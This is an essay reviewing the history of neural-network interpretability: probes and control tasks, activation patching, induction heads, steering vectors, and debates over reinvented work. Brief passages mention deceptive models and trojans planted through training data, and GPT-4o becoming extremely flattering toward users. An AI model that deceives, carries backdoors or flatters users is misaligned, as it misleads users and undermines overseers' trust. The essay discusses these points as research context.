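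If they are right, Gorton's extra detectors are further measurements of a quantity the network already represented, and there is no fixed number of curve features to find. The 2020 description of the circuit can still be correct, because later layers receive information about curves through the weights of individual units. But it would then be natural to describe the whole family of curve features, much as Pasupathy and Connor did in 2001 when they gave each V4 cell a position in a continuous space of angles and curvatures.

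## Probes, attention heads and interventions in language models

Language researchers had large collections of text in which linguists had labelled every word with its part of speech and grammatical relations. They trained classifiers, called probes, to predict those labels from a network's activations. But a powerful enough probe may learn the labels whether or not the network represents them.

### Control tasks

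A typical probing experiment has three steps:

1. Run labelled sentences through a language model and save one layer's activation at every word.
2. Train a classifier to predict each word's label from its activation, without changing the language model.
3. Test the classifier on new sentences.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels, but the words themselves contain enough too. If a probe can identify the word "dog" from an activation, it can memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the language model does not represent nouns as a category.

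Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag from the usual 45, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A language model has no reason to represent such tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They then calculated

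selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags.

They tried this on ELMo, a two-layer recurrent language model, and compared its layers with untrained, randomly initialized layers that received the same word vectors.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
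| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Shrinking that hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't reliably help.

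The first row is a problem for anyone who relies on accuracy. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported in 2018 that untrained encoders do nearly as well as trained ones on parts of speech, and that the difference appears only when the probe has less training data. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems to have learned almost nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang point to its higher selectivity and suggest that the probe relied less on word identity in that layer and more on something the model had learned. That is reasonable, but selectivity can also rise just because a layer's activations identify the word less clearly.

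Other researchers looked for a better measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so both a probe's complexity and its errors raise the count. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where control tasks were misleading. Its probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the misleading result to the assumption that only the probe, and never the representation, can account for success on random tags.

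Even a very selective probe shows only that information is present. The model might never use it.

### Correcting a language model with a probe

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested whether a language model used the information their probes found in it. The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose units have a memory cell and gates that control it. The task was number agreement, in which a model should prefer "greet" to "greets" after "the boys near the car", even though the nearest noun is singular.

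They trained probes to predict from the activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. Probes on the second layer's memory cells averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the model went on to choose the right verb form, and 65% where it chose the wrong one. In the sentences the model got wrong, the number information was often already faulty at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

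So they stopped the network just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and shifted the activations a little to reduce the probe's error L:

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h, with η = 0.5.

The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. The shift had little effect on the model's predictions of other words, and probes could still detect it several words later, even in gates that the researchers hadn't modified.

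The test set had only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain amounts to about three sentences. The gain of about 18 on the 369 nonsense sentences is better evidence. The researchers had to supply the right answer for every sentence, so the method can't be used to repair a model in use. It makes sense as a test of the probe, because pushing the activations the way the probe indicated changed the verb several words later. A random push of the same size would have been a good comparison.

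### A circuit for singular and plural

The following year, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues examined the internals of the same LSTM in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They complained, a year before the Circuits articles, that the field had "no mechanistic understanding" of how such networks manage agreement.

"The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models" (Lakretz et al., 2019) reports the effect of switching off each of a network's 1,300 units in turn. Two units had an exceptional effect on whether the network predicted the correct verb form. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing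 either made little difference when the verb came soon after the subject, because a more distributed group of units tracked the number of the latest noun.

An LSTM unit updates its memory cell c at each word by the rule

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ,

where c̃ₜ is a new candidate value and the forget gate f and input gate i lie between 0 and 1. With f = 0 and i = 1, the cell takes the new value. With f = 1 and i = 0, it keeps the old one. A unit that remembers the subject's number therefore has to overwrite its cell at the subject and then hold it until the verb, and the two number units did roughly that.

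Lakretz and colleagues looked for a signal that told the number units' gates whether the verb was still to come. They trained a linear probe to predict each word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree, then examined the units with the largest weights in the probe. Unit 1150 became active at the subject and stayed active until the subject's verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and then its activity dropped. Its connections to the two number units' forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its connections to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below. When unit 1150 is active, these connections push the number units toward retaining their current values and blocking input from new nouns.

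This is a circuit in the sense of "Zoom In", found in a language model, and the evidence for it combines a probe, ablation and a reading of the weights. The account is partial, since the other syntax units had no easily interpretable behaviour and the researchers didn't rebuild the mechanism by hand, as Cammarata's group later did for curves. They did replicate the main results in networks trained from other starting points. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) tested the same mechanism on harder sentences and compared the network with people.

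### Attention heads that survive pruning

By then most language researchers were moving to transformers. An attention head's weights are easy to display, and researchers soon catalogued heads that attend to the previous word, or from a verb to its object. Like a probe's results, these catalogues don't show whether the model uses the information, because a head may attend to the object without that attention affecting the output.

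Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the 48 attention heads in a translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to rank the heads by importance and found three roles among the important ones. Positional heads put their largest weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed a grammatical relation. One head in the first layer favoured the rarest word in the sentence.

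Adjectives usually stand right next to their nouns, so a head that always attends to the next word could appear to track the relation between them. Voita and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the most common position for the relation, and required the head to do at least 10% better. The best head for linking verbs to their objects in an English–Russian model was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the rule. The best head for linking nouns to their adjectives was right 74% of the time, against 72% for the rule, which is little evidence that it tracks grammar rather than position.

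To find out which heads were necessary, they multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The full model scored about 30 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and ten encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points of that score. For film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model. Heads with recognisable roles were removed last, and a model with 17 heads still had heads in all three roles.

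The encoder kept learning during the pruning, and some positional heads started to follow grammatical relations as other heads were removed. The procedure therefore differs somewhat from switching heads off, and the result is better evidence of which roles a translation model needs than of which heads the original model relied on.

Theorists have since tried to explain why heads specialise and why so many can still be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) derives both from how heads share a limited capacity for matching words. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) uses a simplified model with H heads and F hidden features to find, in which removing about H − F heads causes little loss and leaves roughly one head per feature.

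### From causal mediation to activation patching

Pruning shows that a head matters to translation in general. To learn what a component contributes to a particular behaviour, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from medical statistics in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A drug may affect a patient directly, and also indirectly if it causes headaches and the patient takes aspirin for them, which makes the aspirin a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated heads and neurons in GPT-2 as mediators between the prompt and the model's gender bias.

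After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The indirect effect through a neuron is measured by keeping "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to the value it has when the prompt says "man". The direct effect is measured by putting "man" in the prompt and holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

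Vig and colleagues needed a different test for the attention heads. They took prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were in two middle layers. They repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights and found no such concentration.

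In the same month, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) swapped activations for a more ambitious purpose, to test whether BERT followed a specific algorithm after training on natural language inference. If something is an elm, it is a tree, but if something is not a tree, it is not an elm, so "not" reverses the inference. The algorithm works out the relation between two words, such as "elm" and "tree", stores it, and reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

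They first trained probes, with control tasks, at 36 places in the network. The probes could read the stored relation with high selectivity at all but two of these places, so they gave very little information about where BERT kept it. They then ran what they called interchange interventions, in which they replaced the activation at one place with the activation from another example and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicts when its stored relation changes. They did this for every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps in all.

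The largest group of examples in which every swap agreed with the algorithm had 98 members, under 4% of the total. Geiger and colleagues calculate that even groups of 20 would almost never arise if swaps had random effects, so BERT was doing something like the algorithm for those words. They tested only one place exhaustively, so a better search might find larger groups.

Researchers now usually call this kind of experiment activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it roughly as follows:

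1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the Louvre prompt and save the activation of the component under study.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for the other components.

With the nurse and man prompts, activation patching measures Vig's indirect effect. When an algorithm is added to predict the output after each swap, it becomes an interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda list both older names as synonyms, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the two 2020 papers with first applying the technique to neural networks. In this report's terms, later researchers renamed the technique and then extended it, mainly by working out what its results mean.

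They also point out that the results of copying activations between runs can depend on the direction of copying. Suppose component C is on only if A and B are both on, and both are on for the normal prompt and off for an altered one. Copying A's normal activation into the altered run leaves C off, because B is still off, so A looks irrelevant. Copying A's altered activation into the normal run turns C off, so A looks essential. If C needs only one of the two, the results are reversed. An experiment in one direction can therefore miss components that an experiment in the other would find.

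Real models contain both arrangements. Some have backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual one, and in one study the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. The same redundancy made ablation hard to interpret in image networks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found that the measure and the method of altering the prompt could change which components seemed important. Attribution patching, the faster estimate, depends on the same choices.

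### Induction heads

Elhage's group described induction heads in 2021, in transformers with two layers and only attention heads. Take a text that begins "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage, and Ada". At the position of "Lovelace", a head in the first layer stores a record that the previous word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. The two heads can do this for any two words, including random ones that never occurred together in training. A network with one layer can't do this, because the first head must store the record before the second head can use it.

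The first of the two heads is a positional head of the kind Voita's group had counted. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe such heads as widely accepted from earlier work. The earlier catalogues did not explain how one head uses another's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are otherwise quick to point out repetition, also consider this explanation the step beyond earlier studies. It was new for attention heads, but Lakretz's group had already shown how one unit in a language model controls others through its weights.

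The first replications resembled the hand-built curve detectors. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group had replaced the first head's attention with an exact rule, "attend to the previous word", and recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. A simple rule for the second head recovered about 65%, and another 10% if it also matched sequences of two words, so the textbook description leaves out about a quarter of what that head does.

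Olsson and colleagues also made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting words late in a text better than words near the start. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of heads. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the improvement from context appeared in the same period. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too.

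"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) showed that removing induction heads from small attention-only models reduced the benefit of context. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the paper's own summary rated it as medium. Something else that forms in the same period of training could be responsible for part of the effect. The paper also followed a mechanism through training, which was unusual in 2022 and may have extended the earlier work more than the heads themselves did.

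### Truth probes and steering vectors

In the 2020s, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, among others, revived linear probes for a new purpose, training them to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe group this work with the older probes and argue that the same objections apply, including the lack of a causal test. But Marks and Tegmark did run a causal test, changing the activations to see whether the model would treat false statements as true.

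A harder objection to truth probes is that true statements differ from false ones in other ways. "Paris is in France" is also a more common kind of sentence than "Paris is in Peru", and a probe might be detecting how common the sentence is. Control tasks don't rule this out, because they measure memorisation, and commonness would be a real property of the representation, though not the one the probe is meant to detect. Vig's group cite a 2019 study by Barrett and colleagues in which classifiers meant to detect bias in representations had relied on accidental patterns in their training data and failed on new data. The sensible test is to use false statements that sound likely and true ones that sound odd, on subjects the probe wasn't trained on.

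A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. The usual recipe is to run two contrasting prompts, subtract one activation from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model processes something else:

v = h(prompt A) − h(prompt B), h′ = h + αv.

Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of word-vector arithmetic, and the method does use the same subtraction that turned "king" into "queen". With word vectors, though, the researcher then simply looked up the word nearest to the result. In a language model, later layers process the altered activation, so the output text shows whether the model uses the direction.

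That makes steering more than a new name for word arithmetic, but the causal part had a precedent too. If a probe is a logistic classifier, with weights w and a predicted probability p for a label y, then the correction that Giulianelli's group applied in 2018 works out as

h′ = h + η(y − p)w.

This adds a multiple of one fixed direction. If the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, the shift is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times w. If it gives the right answer a probability of 1, the shift is zero. A steering vector drops the factor (y − p), so it doesn't require the right answer for each sentence. Researchers could therefore use it on open-ended text, as Radford's group had done with their sentiment unit.

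More recently, some researchers have tried to explain a mechanism first and then steer with it. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) worked out a circuit in a transformer and used it to choose which activations to edit. Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly steered models with units selected by reading what they do. If an edit works for the reason given in advance, that is better evidence for the explanation than finding a vector that happens to work.

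### Controls in 2026

Some of the older controls are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, teaches selectivity as a baseline for probes. It describes a control task as one that gives inputs random labels, but omits that each word must keep the same random tag wherever it appears. The original method depends on this, because it lets a probe learn a word's tag from one sentence and use it in another. If every occurrence had a fresh random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and even a probe with a very large capacity to memorise would look selective.

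*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction can't show whether a model needs the information. Its control probes were trained on labels shuffled between sequences. On one task, real probes scored at least 99.97% and the controls between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Subtracting the score of such a control shows how far the real probe beats guessing, but shows little about memorisation.

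*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) stayed closer to Hewitt and Liang's idea. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position. In the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat the second control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the average margin was about 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

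These examples show that researchers still know the method, but not how many use it. Researchers agree less about what a proper control for activation patching would be. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a public checklist that reviewers could amend. Its draft for patching includes recording results without a patch, confirming that the altered prompt is a realistic input, and repeating the experiment with other measures, prompts and random seeds. It doesn't include running the same experiment on an untrained model, the control that Vig's group used in 2020.

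## Why earlier findings were missed, renamed or repeated

In 2022 Neel Nanda's popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had both used the technique in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention the mistake in their history of how researchers came to overlook work that was only a few years old. They call the cause a historical accident. The circuits programme began in computer vision, where its aims were new. Its researchers then moved to language models, which others were already studying with similar aims, and didn't engage with that work.

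### Two communities

When the programme started, "machine learning" mostly meant work on images. Saphra went through the 2020 papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and found that more than three times as many referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the main language conferences. Someone trained in that setting could easily think that interpretability meant saliency maps, which language researchers used only occasionally. Language researchers had been publishing detailed studies of what networks learn about grammar since 2016, and in 2020 their main conference gave interpretability its own track.

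Many who joined the circuits programme after its move came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They worried that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because the findings might help others build more capable AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken language researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest, when many of those researchers didn't know the forums existed.

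Their most concrete evidence is that several popular tutorials and guides for newcomers begin their coverage of language models with work from 2021 or 2022. A student who relied on one would start after Lakretz's circuit for singular and plural, control tasks for probes, and the first experiments with activation patching.

From 2023, language researchers complained on social media about repeated work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi said that one reported ability of language models was probably not new, but granted that current models were probably much better at it. These posts show real irritation, but they come from people who had noticed an omission, so we can't use them to estimate how common omissions were. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to one community or the other by their lead authors' background and contacts. This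 suits a history of two social groups, but it makes the boundary look sharper than sorting by method would.

The word "mechanistic" added to the confusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the term, and the agreement circuit that Lakretz's group found in 2019 fits three of them.

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Lakretz's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Causal accounts of the steps inside a network | Included |
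| Broad technical | Any study of a network's activations or weights | Included |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community | Excluded |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Included |

Some researchers want an even narrower technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. By that definition, the usual account of induction heads would be incomplete, because it doesn't explain how a model detects that a text is repeating. Nanda avoided a strict definition in his guide, saying that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Readers who used culture to identify relevant work would have had little reason to check linguistics papers.

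Funding and student interest then encouraged language researchers to adopt the term. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and many prospective students wanted to work on it. So while newcomers gave old techniques new names, established researchers also relabelled their existing work. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making the whole subject popular.

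### Casper's charge and the replies

Stephen Casper made a similar complaint in 2023, but from within the AI safety community. The year before, Casper had co-written a survey of methods for understanding networks. One of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and safety researchers had done a significant part of the work covered in only four. Yet Casper had often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start on projects without spending much time reading. Casper argued that this advice led them to reinvent, reframe or rename others' earlier work.

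The most detailed example concerned units with several meanings. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described representations that entangle different properties of the input, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. According to Casper, the circuits programme took up much the same problem under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition", and the new terms cut a generation of researchers off from the older methods. Casper also pointed to a 2022 activation function from Anthropic that makes the units in a layer compete. Neuroscientists call this lateral inhibition, and AlexNet had already used a form of it.

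Other examples were closer to complaints about wording. "Contrast-consistent search" trains a classifier on a model's activations for paired true and false statements. Casper would have called it contrastive probing, and noted that the paper introducing it didn't discuss earlier research on probes. Casper also considered detecting deceptive models almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a network by tampering with its training data, but acknowledged that many safety researchers already knew of this connection.

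Casper's broadest criticism was that reverse-engineering a network amounts to writing a program that explains it. Computer scientists have textbooks on getting machines to write programs from examples or translate them between languages, and they know these methods scale badly. Casper concluded that explaining small networks by hand would never lead to explaining large ones, and that researchers needed to automate the search for hypotheses.

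Several readers replied that "reinventing" was too strong. One thought it reasonable to advise interpretability researchers to study program synthesis, but said that a similarity between two problems doesn't mean that someone has repeated the work. Another pointed out that almost any paper looks less original to someone who searches the literature with hindsight, and asked for older papers that had made the same points with similar experiments. A third objected that deception is a vaguer category than trojans, since it depends on the model's reasoning and may not show up as wildly different behaviour.

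A missing citation alone doesn't show whether researchers had read the earlier work. Also in the comments, a reader asked why the developers of causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of a network, had not engaged with closely related work by Geiger and colleagues. One of the developers answered that they knew the work well and thought their own was different in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it in their post.

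Casper's main example only partly holds up. Disentanglement methods mostly look for as many properties as a layer has dimensions, whereas the superposition hypothesis concerns layers that represent more features than they have units. Bricken's group drew this distinction later in 2023, and added that forcing each dimension to have one meaning would usually make a network perform worse, because the network would have to discard features.

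But the two problems look the same to someone who inspects one unit at a time. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, who were studying circuits, described resolving polysemantic units as "essentially the problem studied in the literature of disentangling representations". They cited no papers from that literature, which they thought focused too much on known features in networks that generate data.

### Fresh terms and fresh eyes

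One reader defended reinvention, arguing that restating a problem can reveal consequences of existing knowledge that people had missed, and that working out a result for oneself teaches skills that reading about it may not. Casper accepted that this can happen but saw no sign of it in these cases.

A plausible example is *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), which returned to an illustration that Simon Thorpe had published in 1989. The task is to represent 16 objects, four shapes in each of four colours, using on-off units. A "local" code needs 16 units, one for each combination, such as red triangles. A code with separate units for colours and shapes needs eight. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns.

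Olah argues that the eight-unit and four-unit codes save units in different ways, so the codes don't form a single scale from local to distributed. The eight-unit code uses composition, describing an object by combining independent features, while the four-unit code uses superposition, representing more items than it has units. Composition and superposition compete for the same patterns. Four units can represent 16 items if only one item is ever present, but four features that can occur in any combination use all 16 patterns.

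In the eight-unit code, a later unit can respond to anything red by reading one unit, but in the dense code it generally can't pick out a colour with any weighted sum. Someone who reads that a network has "distributed representations" therefore doesn't know whether its features are easy to separate.

In the note, Olah admitted that he had no comprehensive knowledge of research on neural coding or connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. He claimed no novelty and asked readers to point him to anyone who had made the distinction before. This is a good way to enter an unfamiliar field, but it relies on readers who already know the earlier work to identify it.

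### What the reference lists show

We can partly test the charge that later researchers ignored earlier work by checking the references in the main documents. "Zoom In" has 44 references, including Erhan on activation maximisation, Zhou on object detectors, Network Dissection, multifaceted units, Karpathy's text units, Radford's sentiment unit, and three papers on comparing representations, among them Li's study of convergent learning. It also cites researchers who disagreed, such as Morcos and colleagues on ablation and several groups who thought that vision networks mainly detect texture. Olah and colleagues state that others had already suggested claims like their first and third. The charge is plainly wrong for the study of single units in vision.

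The reference list has gaps in other areas. Its oldest paper on artificial neural networks is Erhan's from 2009, so it misses the readable networks of the 1980s. Only five references concern language, and none is to the work on grammar that language researchers had been publishing since 2016. The list also omits speech research, Pospisil's work, sparse coding, and Arora's work on word senses, where the term "superposition" had already appeared.

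A reference list can also understate what researchers knew. Olah and colleagues talked to relevant experts in neuroscience even where they did not cite the field's papers. They thank Bruno Olshausen, a founder of sparse coding, for comments and support, and credit Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, with persuading them that families of units were important. They had also presented their ideas informally at a neuroscience centre.

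Elhage and colleagues revised "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) after publication. In an early version, they traced superposition to the circuits programme's own work on polysemantic units, and separately to research on storing several models in one set of weights. That account doesn't mention Arora. In a later version, they call Arora's work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they know of, include a new discussion of sparse coding, and thank two people for pointing out related work that the team had missed.

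One of those two was Trenton Bricken, first author of the following year's paper on sparse autoencoders. That paper cites the earlier dictionaries for word vectors and BERT, other attempts to decompose word vectors, and several papers on disentangling. In three years, the programme had gone from citing no earlier work on this one topic to giving a fair history of it.

Golden's workshop paper on exact maps and the 2026 paper on stable dictionaries both credited later work instead of the earliest studies that had used much the same methods. Researchers seem to find a forerunner more easily once a well-known paper has cited it. Arora's and Faruqui's work is now part of the standard history of dictionaries, but no well-known paper has cited the speech studies.

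### Which causes fit the evidence

A change of architecture can explain why people stopped using particular findings, but not why they lost track of methods. Lakretz's circuit depends on the gates of an LSTM, which have no direct counterpart in a transformer, so a newcomer to transformers might reasonably have thought it obsolete. But Vig and Geiger had studied GPT-2 and BERT, which are transformers, and Nanda's guide still credited their technique to someone else. Control tasks for probes also work on any network.

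Some of the old evidence was also weak. Szegedy's group judged rows of photographs by eye, and Karpathy's group chose the clearest units. Weak evidence is a good reason to repeat an experiment, but not to leave out the earlier work. Olah and colleagues, for example, cited the studies of convergent learning that they found inconclusive.

Publishing outside journals probably had mixed effects. Researchers didn't have to satisfy a reviewer who knew the older literature, but Elhage's group could revise their paper when readers told them what they had missed, and the question about causal scrubbing was answered in public. Academic workshops don't reliably catch omissions either, as Golden's show.

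Earlier findings were also missed because circuits researchers and language researchers met in different places. The circuits researchers had their own channel on Slack, a chat service, from the beginning. In 2020 it had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active. When newcomers later began to publish at conferences, they preferred general machine learning venues to those specialising in language. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that a rule restricting the sharing of drafts had put people off the language conferences, though the organisers have since dropped it. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit their work, and the 2023 workshop held a panel on the divide.

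New vocabulary then kept earlier and later work separate. Someone who searches for "activation patching" may not find work on "causal mediation" or "interchange intervention", and a search for "polysemantic" won't lead to "multifaceted". This is worst for people who learned the subject from a reading list that starts in 2021, because they don't know which older terms to try.

This combination fits the language cases well. The newcomers knew the literature of their old field and missed much of the literature of their new one, as Saphra and Wiegreffe's account predicts. The combination fits the neglect of Pospisil less well, since that study was about vision and the circuits researchers were in close contact with neuroscientists. Funding seems to explain why people adopted the new label better than it explains why they missed old papers. It may have contributed indirectly to the missed papers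 by bringing in many people at once who had little time to read.

### Whether the field has progressed

Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to a field without a paradigm, as the historian Thomas Kuhn used the term. Researchers in such a field don't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge a result, and Kuhn thought they struggle to be productive. This may be another reason why findings get lost, because each new group has grounds for starting again if nobody agrees on what would settle whether single units matter. Olah and colleagues were more hopeful about the long run. They wrote that microscopes were neglected for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings of 1665 showed what they could do.

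Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the field has had long enough. They say that companies and institutes have spent millions of dollars over a decade and a half, and that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They list five disappointments:

- feature visualisation, whose pictures are often hard to interpret;
- saliency maps that barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network;
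- the BERT neurons that seemed to change meaning with the dataset;
- a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, which took months and found components that worked less well after a slight change to the task's format;
- sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Google DeepMind, which had run that last test, announced in March 2025 that it was giving such research lower priority.

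They also offer a reason to expect failure. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could build a far smaller model that did the same job. A shorter explanation has to leave out rare cases, and those are often the dangerous ones. The argument works against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, such as how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that safety researchers care about.

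Hendrycks and Hiscott say that feature visualisation was introduced in 2015, but Erhan's group had described the basic method six years earlier. They also count saliency maps as a failure of mechanistic interpretability, although Olah chose that name to distinguish the field from work on saliency maps. Some of the failures they cite are findings that interpretability researchers made about their own methods. These researchers learned something by finding out why top-activating examples mislead, even if they haven't yet built anything useful with that knowledge.

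Some researchers who don't study circuits also overlook earlier work. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns across many units and uses them to control a model. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper that introduced this approach. When it appeared in 2023, Belinkov called it important work but complained that it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years.

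Potts (2025) answers several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Some think that large networks are too complex to explain. Potts replies that these networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists face a harder problem and haven't given up. Other sceptics see no practical results, and Potts offers them examples. Zeiler and Fergus used their 2013 method for inspecting units to design a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to transformers. Research on causal explanations improved methods for steering language models.

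These examples are good evidence against "roughly nonexistent". Potts goes further and argues that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, including informal analysis guided by intuition. Including informal analysis makes the claim much easier to defend but less informative, since almost any careful engineering would then count as interpretability. A sceptic could also accept the claim and still doubt the value of the specific methods that interpretability researchers have developed.

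Other defenders object to judging basic research by its uses, and they are right that uses can be hard to foresee. Galileo would have struggled to say what astronomy was good for, and people who didn't yet understand electricity could hardly have listed its applications. But ignoring uses would protect any line of research from criticism, including ones that lead nowhere. A fairer test is whether later studies can rely on earlier ones. By that test the record is uneven. Researchers studying sparse dictionaries built on one another's work once they knew of it, while those studying single units spent more than a decade returning to the same question with different measures.

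Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety, the purpose that brought many of the newcomers into the field. In August 2025 Potts still had no safety success story to cite. Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of circuits or activations gave a warning or helped with the fix. To judge how risky a model was, Potts would for now rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, alongside a serious long-term investment in interpretability for when such tests are no longer enough.
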